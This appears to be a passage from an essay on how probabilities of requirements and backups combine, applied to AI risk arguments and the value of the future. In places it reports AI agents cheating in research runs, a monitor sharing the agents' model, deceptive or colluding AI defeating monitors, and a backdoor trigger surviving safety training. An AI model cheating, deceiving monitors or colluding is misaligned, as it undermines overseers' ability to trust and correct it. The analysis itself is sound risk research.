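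Many cases fall in between. If two general methods each cover five requirements and each take five units of effort to find on average, the turning point comes at about 7 units of total effort, compared with 23 for ten separate problems (own calculation). The length of the flat start depends on the number of separate causes, and a long list of requirements may have only a few. But a shared cause that responds slowly to effort adds a flat start of its own.

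### One research method and ten failures

Recent AI safety research offers some evidence on whether one piece of work can help with many problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and checked its scores on three to five standard tests.

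The agents found methods that improved the scores on all ten failures. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for testing on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one.

The scoring itself nearly required the agents to do well on every test. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which for three tests is the cube root of the product. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, and one that closed 80%, 80% and 0% would score zero (own calculation).

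The ten failures shared a way of working, but each needed a separate search and fix. This kind of common cause lowers the cost of solving every problem, but each must still be solved separately. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers used for training. That is less than the $1,200 one human researcher would earn for eight hours on a single idea at the study's rate of $150 an hour (own calculation). If a tool makes work on every requirement ten times faster, the flat start takes a tenth as long but remains the same share of the whole job.

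Another experiment came closer to a general fix. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two much larger models, with all ten behaviours scored together. They reduced the ten failures jointly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported a smaller result of this kind in March, in which one automated system reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to break its rules).

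Ten successes out of ten are also some evidence about an eleventh problem. If a research method is equally likely to have a 99% or an 81% success rate, ten successes raise the expected chance of another from 90% to 96.9% (own calculation). This inference holds only if the next problem resembles the first ten, which all had public tests. The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and contrasts these problems with ones where people struggle to judge whether a solution works. The results also don't show that the agents met ten requirements, because a failure can be reduced without being eliminated.

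Solutions that share a method can also share its faults. The monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents, so a trick that neither recognized as cheating could have inflated the results for several failures at once. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs.

Tests at different companies can also fail for the same reason. In 2026, Meta and Google both had incidents in tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. This does not show that the same fault caused both, and a contractor that works for many companies will be involved in many incidents even if it is no worse than its rivals. Still, companies that share a contractor are exposed to the same mistakes. If each contractor's test set-up has a 10% chance of being unsafe, two companies with separate contractors both avoid an incident 81% of the time and both have one 1% of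 the time. If they share a contractor and its set-up, these figures become 90% and 10% (own calculation). Sharing is therefore better if safety requires both companies to avoid an incident, but worse if one company is meant to be a backup for the other, because both are more likely to fail together.

### Requirements that compete or conflict

Some requirements make each other less likely to succeed. Suppose one person has four weeks for two tasks, and each task is equally likely to take one week or three. The person would certainly finish either task alone, but has only a 75% chance of finishing both, because two slow tasks take six weeks. Multiplying the chances of finishing each task alone would give 100%.

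Competition for attention can lower S even more. In the management example, the requirements all did well or badly together. Now suppose that a team always neglects one of its ten requirements, and that nobody can predict which. The neglected one has a 9% chance of success and the other nine have 99% each. Every requirement still has an average chance of 90%, but S is 0.99 to the ninth power times 0.09, or 8.2% (own calculation). With a common cause it was 51.3%, and with independence it was 34.9%.

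Requirements can also conflict, when the work that meets one undermines another. A model trained to refuse every request would never help with a harmful one, but it would be useless. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any training method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. They also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Some ideas improved safety but failed the check on abilities, and for three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. This shows that a first attempt to meet one aim can easily undermine the other, but not that the two are incompatible, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results.

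*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes how banning research on powerful AI could make such AI harder to control. A serious accident might lead governments to ban the research and cause funding to disappear. If somebody built a powerful system anyway, people might have only outdated methods for controlling it. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where one might argue that the reaction to accidents delayed safer reactor designs. He is discussing alternative ways to survive, only one of which has to work, but the same conflict would lower the chance of success in a project that needed both a ban and control. Even if the estimate for each were reasonable alone, multiplying them could overstate the chance that both succeed.

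### Uncertainty about stacked probabilities

The difference between shared and separate uncertainty is central to a dispute about AI risk. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that when people are unsure about each probability in a chain, worlds with a low risk of catastrophe are more common than they think. The essay used Carlsmith's six conditions for catastrophe, so multiplying the probabilities gives the risk of catastrophe rather than the chance of success.

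Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Their pooled probabilities for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, and Bates gave 1.6% as the best single estimate. Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

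As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four because the chances are multiplied, so one low chance is enough to keep the risk low.

Bates obtained the 1.6% by averaging the log-odds of the results and converting that average back into a probability, a method known as the geometric mean of odds. In the two-step case, this method gives 12.5%, while the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% is 25%. Several readers objected that the arithmetic mean is the relevant probability. An insurer that charged 12.5% of the insured sum in the two-step case would, on average, pay out twice as much as it collected (own calculation).

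Uncertainty about the inputs does not change the arithmetic mean if it is independent from step to step. In that case,

$$E[p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n] = E[p_1] \times E[p_2] \times \cdots \times E[p_n],$$

where E stands for the arithmetic mean. Both steps in the example average 50%, and 0.5 × 0.5 is again 25%. The survey followed the same rule. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and when a reader asked Bates to multiply the six average answers without any simulation, the result was 9.74%. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% therefore came from using a different kind of average, since the pooled answers behind the 18.7% were geometric means of odds.

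Defenders of the geometric mean cite two large studies in which combining people's predictions this way produced better forecasts than using the arithmetic mean. That is a good reason to consider it for pooling opinions about one question, but a weaker reason to use it across a list of possible worlds, only one of which is real, because the overall chance of catastrophe is then the sum of each world's probability multiplied by the risk in that world.

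A second objection was that the uncertainties in the survey were not independent. One reader imagined two forecasters, one who gives 10% for each of six steps and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing one of them at random for each step treats their disagreements as unrelated, and the average falls to 2.6% (own calculation). If one forecaster is right about AI and the other wrong, their disagreement is a common cause across the steps, and it raises the average product just as uncertainty about management did.

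The survey showed a milder version of this. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 17.3%, nearly twice the figure from mixing different people's answers. Bates replied that most of the answers were only weakly correlated, and that an error of this size mattered little when the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. The reply is a better defense of the claim that low-risk worlds are common than of the 1.6% figure.

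People's direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe were also much higher than the products of their answers to the six steps. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% for the direct estimates and about 2.3% for the products. Some people may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six steps. Others may have overestimated the probability of a chain of events, as Bar-Hillel's subjects did with the marbles, or answered the later steps without fully assuming the earlier ones.

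Bates's more lasting point is that a single average can hide differences that matter for decisions. Suppose that in the two-step case a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and stopping the project a loss of 30. Someone who knows only that the risk is 25% should continue, with an expected loss of 25. Someone who could find out which world they were in would stop only where the risk was 81%, and the expected loss would fall to (1 + 9 + 9 + 30)/4, or about 12 (own calculation). Finding out is worth up to about 13, even though the average risk stays at 25% until the answer is known. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend much more on learning whether the risk is high or low.

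Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. He suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another who says 25% might be only 0.1% certain of catastrophe and 0.3% certain of safety, the same one-to-three ratio, with the other 99.6% unknown. New evidence could change the second expert's estimate far more easily than the first's.

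## Backup routes to the same goal

There is often more than one way to meet a requirement. Such routes are in parallel, so the requirement goes unmet only if every route fails. If m routes are independent, their chances of failure multiply, and the chance that at least one works is

$$S = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m).$$

If two routes each have a 70% chance of success, both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so at least one succeeds 91% of the time. Partial backup helps too. If five pumps are each 90% reliable, a system that needs all five works 59.0% of the time, and one that needs only three works 99.1% of the time (own calculation).

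Backup routes also change how success responds to effort. In the earlier search for ten keys in ten fields, all ten keys were required to open the vault, and the last tenth of the work added 65 percentage points to the chance of success. If any one key could open the vault, the first tenth of the work would add those 65 points (own calculation).

### Backing up the parts or the whole

Suppose a project has ten requirements and one route to each, and each route has an independent 70% chance of working. S is then 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. Adding a second such route to each requirement raises S to 0.91 to the tenth power, or 38.9%. If the ten extra routes instead form a second copy of the whole project, run separately from the first, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.028)², or 5.6%. Matching the 38.9% would take about 17 complete copies (own calculation).

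Each copy has three failures on average. If the first copy fails only at requirement 3 and the second only at requirement 7, the project has a working route to every requirement, but the working routes are in different copies. Backing up each part lets people combine them. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose one route per requirement, and the project succeeds if any of them works. Two separate copies allow only two of these combinations. So whenever either copy would succeed, part-by-part backups using the same twenty routes would also succeed, even if the routes' failures are related.

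The smaller the part that people can replace, the better the result.

| What has a backup | S (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| The whole project | 5.6% |
| Each half, of five requirements | 9.5% |
| Each pair of requirements | 22.2% |
| Each requirement | 38.9% |

These figures assume that the parts are interchangeable, which rocket engines in flight are not, and that people notice a failure in time to switch. If people switch to the backup in time only half the time, S falls from 38.9% to 11.4%. The connection between the routes can also cause failures. If it makes a requirement fail in more than 23% of the cases where at least one route would have worked, the project is more likely to succeed without the backup (own calculation).

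Extra work on the original route is sometimes as good as a backup. If repeated attempts at a constant rate give a 70% chance of success, doubling the effort gives 91%, the same as adding an independent second route with a 70% chance. A different route is much more useful when the first one may be impossible. In the earlier case of ten requirements that each had a 5% chance of being impossible, S could never exceed 59.9%. If each requirement had two independent routes, each with a 5% chance of being impossible, the ceiling would rise to 97.5% (own calculation).

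### When a backup fails with the original

Now suppose that each route still fails 30% of the time, but half of those failures also disable its backup. These shared failures occur in 15% of attempts. Each route also fails separately in another 15%, and the separate failures coincide in about 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of attempts. Both routes therefore fail 17.25% of the time, so each requirement has an 82.75% chance of being met, and S falls from 38.9% to about 15%.

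Adding more routes does not solve this problem if they all share the same weakness (own calculation).

| Routes to each requirement | S if failures are independent | S if half the failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The right-hand column can never exceed 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%. After the second route, reducing the shared weakness helps far more than adding a third or fourth route. In the earlier examples, shared failures between requirements raised S because they concentrated failures in fewer attempts. Shared failures between a route and its backup lower S, because the backup is most likely to fail when the main route has failed.

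### Four ways to survive AI

People who are optimistic about AI often reason as if survival had several backups. Carlsmith listed conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to avoid one. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
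- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

They object to each. Against a technical plateau, they argue that AI systems of roughly human ability could speed up AI research, and that millions of such systems in charge of economies and weapons might be dangerous even without further progress. Some critics say larger language models will never learn to plan, or that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter for decades but probably not for millennia.

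A ban is politically difficult because the world does not agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, the commercial rewards are large, and each developer fears that rivals will continue if it stops. Accidents might change people's minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did for airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. A ban would also have to last far longer than any of the precedents.

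Humanity would survive if powerful systems were merely indifferent to it, but this may not make alignment easier. Companies want AI workers that pursue the interests of some people against others. Almost any goal takes scarce resources, and even an indifferent system might resist human control. If a system did ignore people, developers would build another that was more useful to them. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that current training methods will scale to much more powerful systems.

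Oversight also contains requirements in series, because people must both detect a dangerous system and disable it. An operator could miss the threat, or the off switch could fail. New abilities may appear before anyone has developed safeguards for them, and success would encourage developers to build something more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary forecasters, who give the layers the following chances of success.

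| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their risks of failure on each layer differ only ninefold. The paper wrongly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, which differs less than threefold. It also gives a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for a 5% to 25% chance of success per layer, but the lower figure should be 32% (own calculation).

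Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, the risk is below 5% only if alignment and oversight together have more than a 75% chance of doing so when the plateaus fail. The arithmetic is sound, but the objections don't determine the probabilities used in it. The list of layers may also be incomplete. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed would halve every figure in the last column.

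### Whether the layers are independent

A forecaster who estimates each layer's chance of failure without supposing that the earlier layers have failed, and then multiplies the estimates, is assuming that the layers are independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each layer has an 80% chance of working, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each layer then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying gives a 6.25% risk that all four fail. The true risk is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2, or 20.6%. After one failure the world is probably incompetent, and each further failure makes that more likely. If all the earlier layers have failed, the second, third and fourth layers have only a 32%, 24% and 21% chance of working (own calculation).

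Cappelen and colleagues say that the different layers face structurally independent challenges, though they accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, a system in conflict with humanity is harder both to align and to control. Even if each layer faced completely different problems, the layers could still depend on the same governments, companies and researchers.

One layer can also weaken another. In Grossi's example, a ban left people with outdated methods of control. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse, a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system defeats the technology and destroys humanity. They therefore suggest that some safety work should aim at turning accidents into support for a ban. They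 don't conclude that people should allow every accident, since preventing one avoids real harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

### Christiano's saving throws

Paul Christiano gave an earlier version of the optimistic argument in August 2019, in the AI Impacts interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He described several "saving throws", a term from games for a dice roll that can save a character from harm. There might be no serious alignment problem. If there is one, people might cope with it as it arises, or solve it on paper in advance. If they can't solve it, they might choose not to build the dangerous systems. Even unaligned AI might not be so bad, although he gave this possibility little weight.

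He guessed that alignment failures reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort might halve this. The estimate leaves out other risks from AI, and he said he had made the number up. He also put the odds that a real problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or better. If the second figure applies when the problem is real, there is at most a 44% chance that the problem is real and isn't solved on paper. The other routes would then have to prevent more than three quarters of the remaining loss to bring it down to 10% (own calculation).

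Christiano saw that the throws were correlated, because incompetent people are more likely to fail both at solving the problem and at agreeing not to build dangerous systems. But he also thought that several partial successes could add up to a full one. Suppose that safety takes ten points of protection, and that each of three measures is equally likely to provide none, five or ten. If a single measure has to provide all ten points, the three fail together 8 times in 27. If their points add up, they fail only 4 times in 27, because two half-successes are enough (own calculation). Multiplying the chances that each measure fails alone can therefore overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it.

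Rohin Shah summarised the interview in his newsletter on AI alignment, and a reader replied with a comparison to Kremer's O-ring theory. If AI, pandemics and nuclear war would each destroy the future unless people dealt with them, solving two of the three would not save it. One successful saving throw would be enough to deal with AI, but people would still have to deal with the other two problems.

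### Prevention, response and resilience

Engineers call a system of several protective layers defence in depth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the idea to extinction from any cause. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

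$$p = c \times g \times e,$$

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how easily each can be halved. Suppose a unit of effort could cut one layer's chance of failure from 90% to 80%, or another's from 20% to 10%. The second option halves the overall risk, whereas the first cuts it by only a ninth (own calculation). A ten-point improvement is therefore worth most on the strongest layer when one layer is enough, which often reverses the rule for requirements in series, where it is worth most on the weakest part. A large asteroid that strikes the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, whatever the response, so they would spend the money on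 deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies rather than on the response.

They recommend dividing a large budget among all three layers because of diminishing returns. This follows only if each halving of a layer's chance of failure takes more effort than the one before. Suppose the first halving takes one unit of effort, the second two and the third four. Seven units put into one layer would halve the overall risk three times, to an eighth, while the same seven spread over three layers would halve it five times, to a thirty-second. A planner with only one unit can achieve just one halving, so there is nothing to spread. If repeated attempts succeed at a constant rate, every halving within a layer takes the same effort, and spreading the effort has no advantage over putting it all into the layer where a halving takes the least (own calculation).

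Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't model interactions between layers, but they warn that one event can weaken several. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to the one where they crashed, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes on a separate route. A regional war could similarly weaken the defences against extinction by making countries less willing to cooperate.

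### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Researchers have many techniques for alignment, so that layer may contain several backups. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether these techniques could fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the failures always coincide, the ten are no better than one, and worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make the risk of them failing together about a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent (own calculation).

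They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as very rapid progress in AI, early deception by AI systems, and collusion between them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. The second uses another AI system as the rater, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten the other two, which are vulnerable to collusion as well. Adding either one to RLHF therefore gives no extra protection against these seven conditions.

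The best affordable pair was debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Early deception might defeat representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, isn't vulnerable to collusion or to tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform. But both can fail if a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations. Dung and Mai overlook this shared weakness when they discuss the pair, although their analysis of each technique includes it. It is also uncertain whether debate works in practice.

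Two more ambitious proposals had fewer weaknesses but would be expensive. One is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. In the other, humans break tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results. The paper's table rules out deception and collusion for this second proposal, but its text says both are possible.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A shared weakness means that two techniques could fail under the same condition, but nobody has measured how often they do. Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence of joint failure, from work led by Evan Hubinger in which RLHF and two other standard methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model.

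These results concern techniques within the alignment layer, so they don't show whether bans, alignment and oversight would fail together. But some of the conditions could plausibly affect more than one layer. Deception could defeat the monitors used for oversight as well as the training used for alignment, and developers who won't pay for safe training may also oppose a ban.

The most reliable technique is not always the best backup. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. One candidate backup fails 5% of the time, always in cases where the existing technique also fails. Another fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing technique. Both techniques would fail together 5% of the time with the first candidate and 3% with the second (own calculation).

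### When a measure counts as a backup

A backup must achieve the goal on its own if the original route fails. A detector that finds dangerous AI systems is not a backup for a switch that turns them off, because the switch is useless if nobody knows when to press it. If each works 80% of the time and their failures are independent, both work 64% of the time. Treating them as alternatives would wrongly give 96% (own calculation).

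The next step is to establish how likely the backup is to work when the first measure fails. Its average success rate can be a poor guide, since the two measures may share a weakness. Tests should therefore recreate the first measure's failure, for example by checking whether a monitor catches models that training has failed to make honest.

People must also be able to use the backup in time. Dung and Mai point out that some alignment techniques are easy to combine, while others would require a different way of building AI. The second kind could still be a useful backup, but only if developers recognise that the current approach is failing while they can still change it.

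Finally, the backup must not do too much damage to the original route. If p is the original route's chance once the backup exists, and q is the backup's chance when the original fails, the combined chance is

$$p + (1-p)q.$$

Suppose the original route had a 70% chance of success before anyone added the backup. If p stays at 70% and q, the backup's chance, is 50%, the combined chance is 85%. But people may take less care because they have a backup, or spend money on the backup that the original route needed. If p falls to 60% and q is 20%, the combined chance is 68%, lower than the 70% without a backup (own calculation).

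## Partial success and the value of the future

People often meet a requirement only in part. A vaccine may protect most people who take it, and a court may treat most defendants fairly. Suppose an outcome depends on five such factors, each scored from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). The outcome's value then depends on how the scores combine.

### Three ways to combine five scores

If the overall score is the average, a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. If it is the minimum, it equals the lowest score, however high the others are. If it is the product, each factor scales the value of all the others. Five scores of 0.8 have an average and a minimum of 0.8, but a product of 0.33. When every score is exactly 0 or 1, the minimum and the product agree, and they equal 1 only if all five factors succeed, so conjunctive success is a special case of both.

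Now suppose that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others (own calculation).

| Rule | Mean overall score | Median | Chance of more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Minimum | 0.17 | 0.13 | 3.1% |
| Product | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.08% |

The minimum exceeds 0.5 only if all five scores do, which has a chance of 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1%. The mean of the product is the same number, because the five independent scores average 0.5 each. The last figure in the table takes one more step. Minus the natural logarithm of such a score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, just like the difficulties in the earlier example of observed effort. The product exceeds 0.5 exactly when five of these "difficulties" add up to less than ln(2), or 0.693, so the same gamma formula applies:

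$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=0}^{4}\frac{(\ln 2)^j}{j!} = 0.00075.$$

The product also rises slowly at first. If people perfect one factor after another and leave the rest to chance, the mean score rises from 3.1% of the maximum to 6.3%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. If the score is instead the average of the factors, each perfected factor adds 10 percentage points (own calculation).

### What a product of values claims

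When a project needs every requirement to be met, the chain rule determines how the probabilities combine, and people could check the result by counting how many similar projects succeed. Multiplying values is a judgment about what matters, so counting societies would not test it in the same way. Two people could agree on every fact about a society, including that it scores 0.5 for health and 0.5 for freedom, and still disagree about whether it is half as good as it could be or a quarter as good.

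Even a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how good each one is. The fifth root of the product is the geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to score their AI agents. It ranks all outcomes in the same order as the product does, but it exceeds 0.5 in 26.8% of cases instead of 0.08% (own calculation). "Half as good" therefore has to be defined separately, usually through gambles. Five scores of 0.5 have a product of 0.031, so someone who measures value by the product must prefer a 4% chance of perfection, with nothing otherwise, to the certainty of five half-successes. Someone who uses the geometric mean would want at least a 50% chance of perfection. The very low figures for the product depend on being willing to take the first gamble.

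### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply the product to the long-term future of humanity. They give near-term extinction a value of 0 and a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as an even chance of either. A *mostly-great future* is worth at least 0.5, and a *eutopia* at least 0.9. Their "no easy eutopia" view is that very few of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly-great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

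They accept that this isn't obvious. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war and almost no animal suffering. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of the essay, presents a choice between this world for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. The summary says that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia, but argues that intuition is wrong.

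The first argument is that a single flaw could destroy most of the value of such a world, and the people living in it might not notice. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, gives the clearest example. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a small population of very happy people would lack almost all the value that a vast one could have. Critical-level views measure each life's wellbeing against a positive threshold, so on those views a vast population of short or barely happy lives could be worse than no population at all.

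Digital minds, if they ever have moral status, could greatly outnumber biological people. Owners might treat them as software and leave them far worse off than they could have been. But if they had full voting rights, their numbers might soon give them control of society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

Theories of wellbeing mostly agree today, because money and health help people on almost any theory. They could diverge once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings. A future full of machines in constant bliss might be nearly ideal if only conscious experience matters, and nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too.

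The first settlers of space could capture almost all the resources that humanity will ever reach. A first-come, first-served rule might leave these resources to a handful of people, while dividing them equally might give most of them to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which others would consider an enormous waste.

The essay lists many subtler mistakes, such as caring less about later years than earlier ones. A society that discounts the future by 2% a year would accept a project that made the next year one unit better and every year from the 170th onward half a unit worse, even though the net loss over a million years would be almost 500,000 units (own calculation). In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) gives a similar example in which the losses begin after 150 years, which is slightly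 too soon for a society with a 2% discount rate to accept them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that severe, unnoticed flaws have been normal throughout history, and that by most moral views the present has one too. Many people see a catastrophe in the treatment of tens of billions of farmed animals a year, others in abortion, and others in extreme inequality. These examples show how widely people disagree, but not that value is fragile on any one view. To a person who cares only about conscious experience, a future without autonomy is no worse. The number of factors in the product therefore depends on which moral view is right, and counting everything that somebody cares about may overstate it.

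### The essay's model and its evidence

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same toy model as above, with independent and uniform scores. The expected average score is 0.5 for any number of factors N, but the expected product is 2 to the power −N. For five factors, they report that the product has an expected value of about 0.03, a 75th percentile of 0.034 and a 99.9th percentile of 0.48. A footnote gives six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

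These figures are shares of perfection, but the essay measures futures against the best feasible one. The best feasible value is the 99.99th percentile of the five-factor product, 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs a product of only 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach that, eight times as many as exceed 0.5, and the mean is 4.9% of the best feasible value (own calculation). The target is still narrow by the standard of the essay, which suggests calling a moral view "fussy" if fewer than about 1% of such futures would be mostly-great.

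The support for multiplying comes mainly from two analogies. Wealth is distributed roughly as if many separate causes multiplied together, so people who do well on every cause end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. But this is evidence about how causes produce wealth, not about how much outcomes are worth. The second analogy is more relevant to value. A person whose life is going well apart from chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. This counts against taking the average, but it fits taking the minimum about as well as multiplying, and few people would say that depression makes good friendships worth almost nothing.

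These results also depend on the five scores being independent, and they may not be. Societies that reason well about population ethics may also reason well about digital minds. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 would be 12.9% instead of 0.08%, and the mean would be 16.7% instead of 3.1% (own calculation). Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a later essay from the research organisation that published the series, says that most civilisations would flourish if the factors were correlated enough. With uniform scores, even perfect correlation would not make most civilisations flourish, because five scores of 0.5 still have a product of 0.031. The scores would also have to be usually high.

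The later essay also describes an alternative in which good societies improve themselves. A civilisation with fairly good methods of correcting its beliefs might use them to find better methods, and working institutions might build trust that improves them further. Past some threshold, a mostly-great future would become likely even if nobody had solved every problem in advance. This process is closer to a common cause of success than to a list of separate requirements. The chance of reaching the threshold is unknown.

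### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two parts. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a nearly worthless future this century, whether from extinction or from a permanent loss of control. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best feasible value. Writing P for the first and F for the second,

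$$\text{expected value} \approx P \times F.$$

This is the usual formula for expected value when failure is worth about nothing. It doesn't require values to multiply, so a person can accept it and still reject the five-factor model.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which give an expected value of 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

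The lower factor offers more room for gain for two reasons. There is more of it left to improve, and the other factor, which multiplies the improvement, is larger. The ratio of the two possible gains is

$$\frac{P(1-F)}{F(1-P)},$$

which is the odds of surviving, 4 to 1, divided by the corresponding ratio for Flourishing, 1 to 9. It grows quickly as the two parts move apart.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting Flourishing, compared with Surviving |
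|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

Nobody can perfect either part, so these ratios exaggerate the difference for real decisions. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, one extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth 8 times as much as one of Surviving, but a percentage point may be harder to gain when the starting figure is low. If a unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of either part, it does 4.5 times as much good when spent on Flourishing as on Surviving (own calculation, treating Flourishing as a probability).

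Forethought finds a further reason to lower the figure. A campaigner may give a city bill an even chance because the council is undecided, or because the mayor has already decided and nobody knows which way. Lobbying helps much more in the first case. If p is the true chance of success, adding a little to the log-odds raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), and the average of that over someone's uncertainty is

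$$E[p(1-p)] = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

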